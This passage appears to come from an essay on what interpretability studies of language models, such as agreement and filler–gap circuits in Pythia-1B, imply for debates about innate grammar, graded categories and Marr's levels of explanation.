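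Newer models may well pass both tests, but they learn from far more text than any child hears, so their success would not refute the argument. A model that passed after training on only as much text as a child hears would seriously challenge the argument, if it passed for the right reason. As Lan and colleagues note, a model can pass the easier test just by making "soon" more likely anywhere after "who". Patching the filler–gap mechanism could show whether a model does this. If the mechanism carries information about "who" to both gaps, and doesn't make "soon" more likely in sentences with no place for a gap, the model has learned something close to the rule. Desai and Nair's model would be a good one to test first.

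### Learning grammar without innate rules

Steven Piantadosi drew the opposite conclusion in 2023. He wrote, in a passage that Millière quotes, that the success of large language models "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". His argument is that the models start without a grammar and learn to produce grammatical sentences, so innate grammatical rules can't be necessary for learning to do this.

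Millière separates two claims that language models might refute. The stronger one is that no learner could acquire a grammar from examples alone unless innate knowledge restricted the options. Its defenders often cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which shows that for many classes of languages, no learner is guaranteed to find the right grammar from grammatical examples only. The theorem concerns guaranteed success in an idealised setting, so it does not rule out learning English from text, and language models make the stronger claim hard to defend.

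The evidence is mixed on the weaker claim, that children could not learn particular rules from what they actually hear. In the first BabyLM challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words of text, the best entry scored only about 3% below people on BLiMP. But when Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words of speech to children, the networks formed yes/no questions based on word order or particular words rather than sentence structure. Millière therefore calls the claim that models refute Chomsky's approach "somewhat premature".

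Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment that tests more directly which rule a model has learned. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which every verb came directly after its subject. The text therefore fit both AGREE-RECENT, in which the verb agrees with the most recent noun, and AGREE-SUBJECT, in which it agrees with its subject. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", which is consistent with AGREE-SUBJECT. The conventional network that McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained on ambiguous sentences did not show this preference.

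The data could not have determined this choice, so the models must have had an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Linguists have often assumed that such a bias must restrict which grammars a learner can consider. Futrell and Mahowald argue that it can also be a mild preference for simple solutions in a learner that could represent almost anything. Their argument removes a reason to think hard restrictions are necessary, though they accept that human learners might still have them and that models need far more text than children do.

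All of this depends on what the models learned. The rule "agree with the first noun" also gives "is" after "The key to the cabinets", so if interventions showed that the models followed that rule, the experiment would not be evidence that they had learned structure-dependent agreement. Piantadosi's argument would also be much weaker if grammatical behaviour turned out to come from a long list of separate patterns. The reuse of three attention heads across seven filler–gap constructions is evidence against such a list, although the templates do not rule out simpler linear rules.

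### Whether the rules are graded

In usage-based theories, grammar emerges from the statistics of how people speak, and its categories have fuzzy edges. Linguists have found such theories hard to formalise, and Futrell and Mahowald regard language models as proof that they can work. They cite a 2021 study by Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that BERT represents some subjects as more typical than others. Subjects of verbs with an object were more typical than subjects of passive verbs, as in "The keys were lost", or of verbs without an object. Forcing this representation into a yes-or-no category loses some information.

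On this view, the effects of animacy and frequency could be part of the grammar. A generative linguist would attribute the same effects to performance, and graded behaviour alone can't show which account is right. For example, two models could both give the right verb an average probability of 90%. The first always encodes the subject as fully singular or fully plural, but takes the number from the wrong noun in one sentence out of ten. The second encodes an intermediate value in every sentence, so only its representation of number is graded.

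Researchers could test whether a model's number category is discrete or graded by measuring the signal from an attention head such as L13 H7 across many kinds of subject, including difficult ones such as "the committee", "a number of people" and "each of the boys". Two tight clusters of values would be evidence against a graded category in that model, while intermediate values that also produced intermediate verb preferences would be evidence for one.

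Frequency also needs careful interpretation, because it can affect how a model learns a mechanism without affecting how the mechanism works afterwards. Pythia-1B learned embedded questions faster than pseudo-clefts but ended up using the same attention heads for both. Even a discrete rule can take longer to learn when examples are rare.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* argues that models reuse mechanisms for some grammatical behaviour, which rules out pure memorisation, but that these mechanisms are distributed, depend on frequency and do not amount to a classical symbolic grammar. This is a reasonable description of the evidence so far. It is less useful as a theory, because almost any mixture of reuse and exceptions would fit it unless it predicts where each will occur.

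The survey says researchers making stronger claims should show that a mechanism is causally necessary, that it works beyond the original templates, and that no simpler, frequency-based explanation accounts for it. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B does well on the first requirement and fairly well on the second. The third is still open, since most of the test sentences used single-token nouns and verbs, which tend to be common words. If the circuit handled rare nouns just as well, the "frequency-dependent" part of the intermediate view would be wrong for agreement. The survey also acknowledges that its picture may be too favourable, because so many circuits were found using templates.

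### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. Applied to agreement in Pythia-1B, they look roughly like this:

| Level | Question | Answer for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Choosing a verb form that matches the subject |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it take? | Detect a plural noun, carry its number forward, favour a verb form |
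| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | 18 neurons and head L13 H7 |

A generative theory of competence belongs mostly to the computational level. It specifies which sentences a language allows and what structure they have, but not how a speaker works this out in real time. Finding that a circuit takes unexpected steps therefore doesn't by itself refute the theory. In Pythia-1B, the leading agreement head changed during training while the behaviour stayed nearly constant.

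A circuit can refute the claim that a model has a particular competence. The rule AGREE-SUBJECT refers to the subject as a constituent. If a model's complete mechanism skipped nouns after prepositions and never distinguished the subject from other phrases, the rule would be the wrong description of that model, however many verbs the model got right. Confirming such a claim is harder, because confirmation always depends on which rival rules the researchers have excluded.

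Millière discusses the philosopher Gabe Dupre's argument that even if researchers completely worked out a model's computations, people might use different ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply with Cao and Yamins's Contravariance Principle. According to this principle, a problem with many competing constraints, unlike sorting a list of numbers, should have few solutions, so systems that solve it should resemble each other. Networks trained to recognise objects, for example, developed layers similar to those in the primate visual system.

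The principle has mixed support for grammar. Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B have similar agreement circuits, but both are transformers trained on similar kinds of text. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied relied on memory units instead. If more architectures solved agreement in other ways, it would become harder to argue that the human solution must resemble a transformer's.

Marr's computational level also covers why a system solves one particular problem and not a slightly different one. In Millière's example, "It's raining", the word "it" refers to nothing. A model's ability to predict the word does not explain why English requires a subject there. Generative linguists explain the requirement with a general principle that clauses must have subjects. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, likewise argues that the models are probably of limited use for generalisations across languages,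 which still require theoretical work. A circuit found in an English model would not supply such a principle, even if every neuron in it were labelled.

### Rules that no component stores

A rule of grammatical agreement could be true of a language model even if no part of the model contains a statement of the rule. Similarly, a pocket calculator gives the same answer for two numbers added in either order, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, although no part of it contains the statement "the order doesn't matter."

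Futrell and Mahowald use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern to argue that a grammatical category can be real even if the circuits underlying it are messy. Dennett imagined aliens who predict human movements from atomic physics alone. With enormous effort, they could predict that a certain clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they would not know that the person wants coffee. The desire is real, in Dennett's sense, because mentioning it makes prediction much simpler. Futrell and Mahowald regard "subject" as real for the same reason, in both people and models.

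Some generative linguists have a similar attitude. David Adger, for example, treats the elements of his theories as the best explanation of the facts, without knowing what they correspond to physically. Katzir's comparison with a program suggests the stronger claim that the mind runs the grammar. A real pattern in a model's output would not be enough to establish that.

Dennett's standard for a real pattern is also easy to meet. The rule that skips nouns after prepositions fits Yao and colleagues' test sentences as well as AGREE-SUBJECT does, so both are real patterns in those data. Researchers therefore still need sentences where the two rules disagree, and interventions on those sentences.

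Futrell and Mahowald describe an ideal result using c-command, the relation between "not" and "anybody". In their hypothetical example, one neuron's activation is positive whenever the first of two words c-commands the second, and negative otherwise. They would conclude from this that c-command helps to predict English, that a network can learn it with little built-in bias towards language, and that brains might represent it in a similar way. They don't expect any real experiment to give such a clean result.

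Not finding the neuron would be much harder to interpret. The researchers might have used the wrong method, the model might work without a relation that people need, or people might not need it either. The search for a shared polarity mechanism in Pythia-1B leaves the same three possibilities open.
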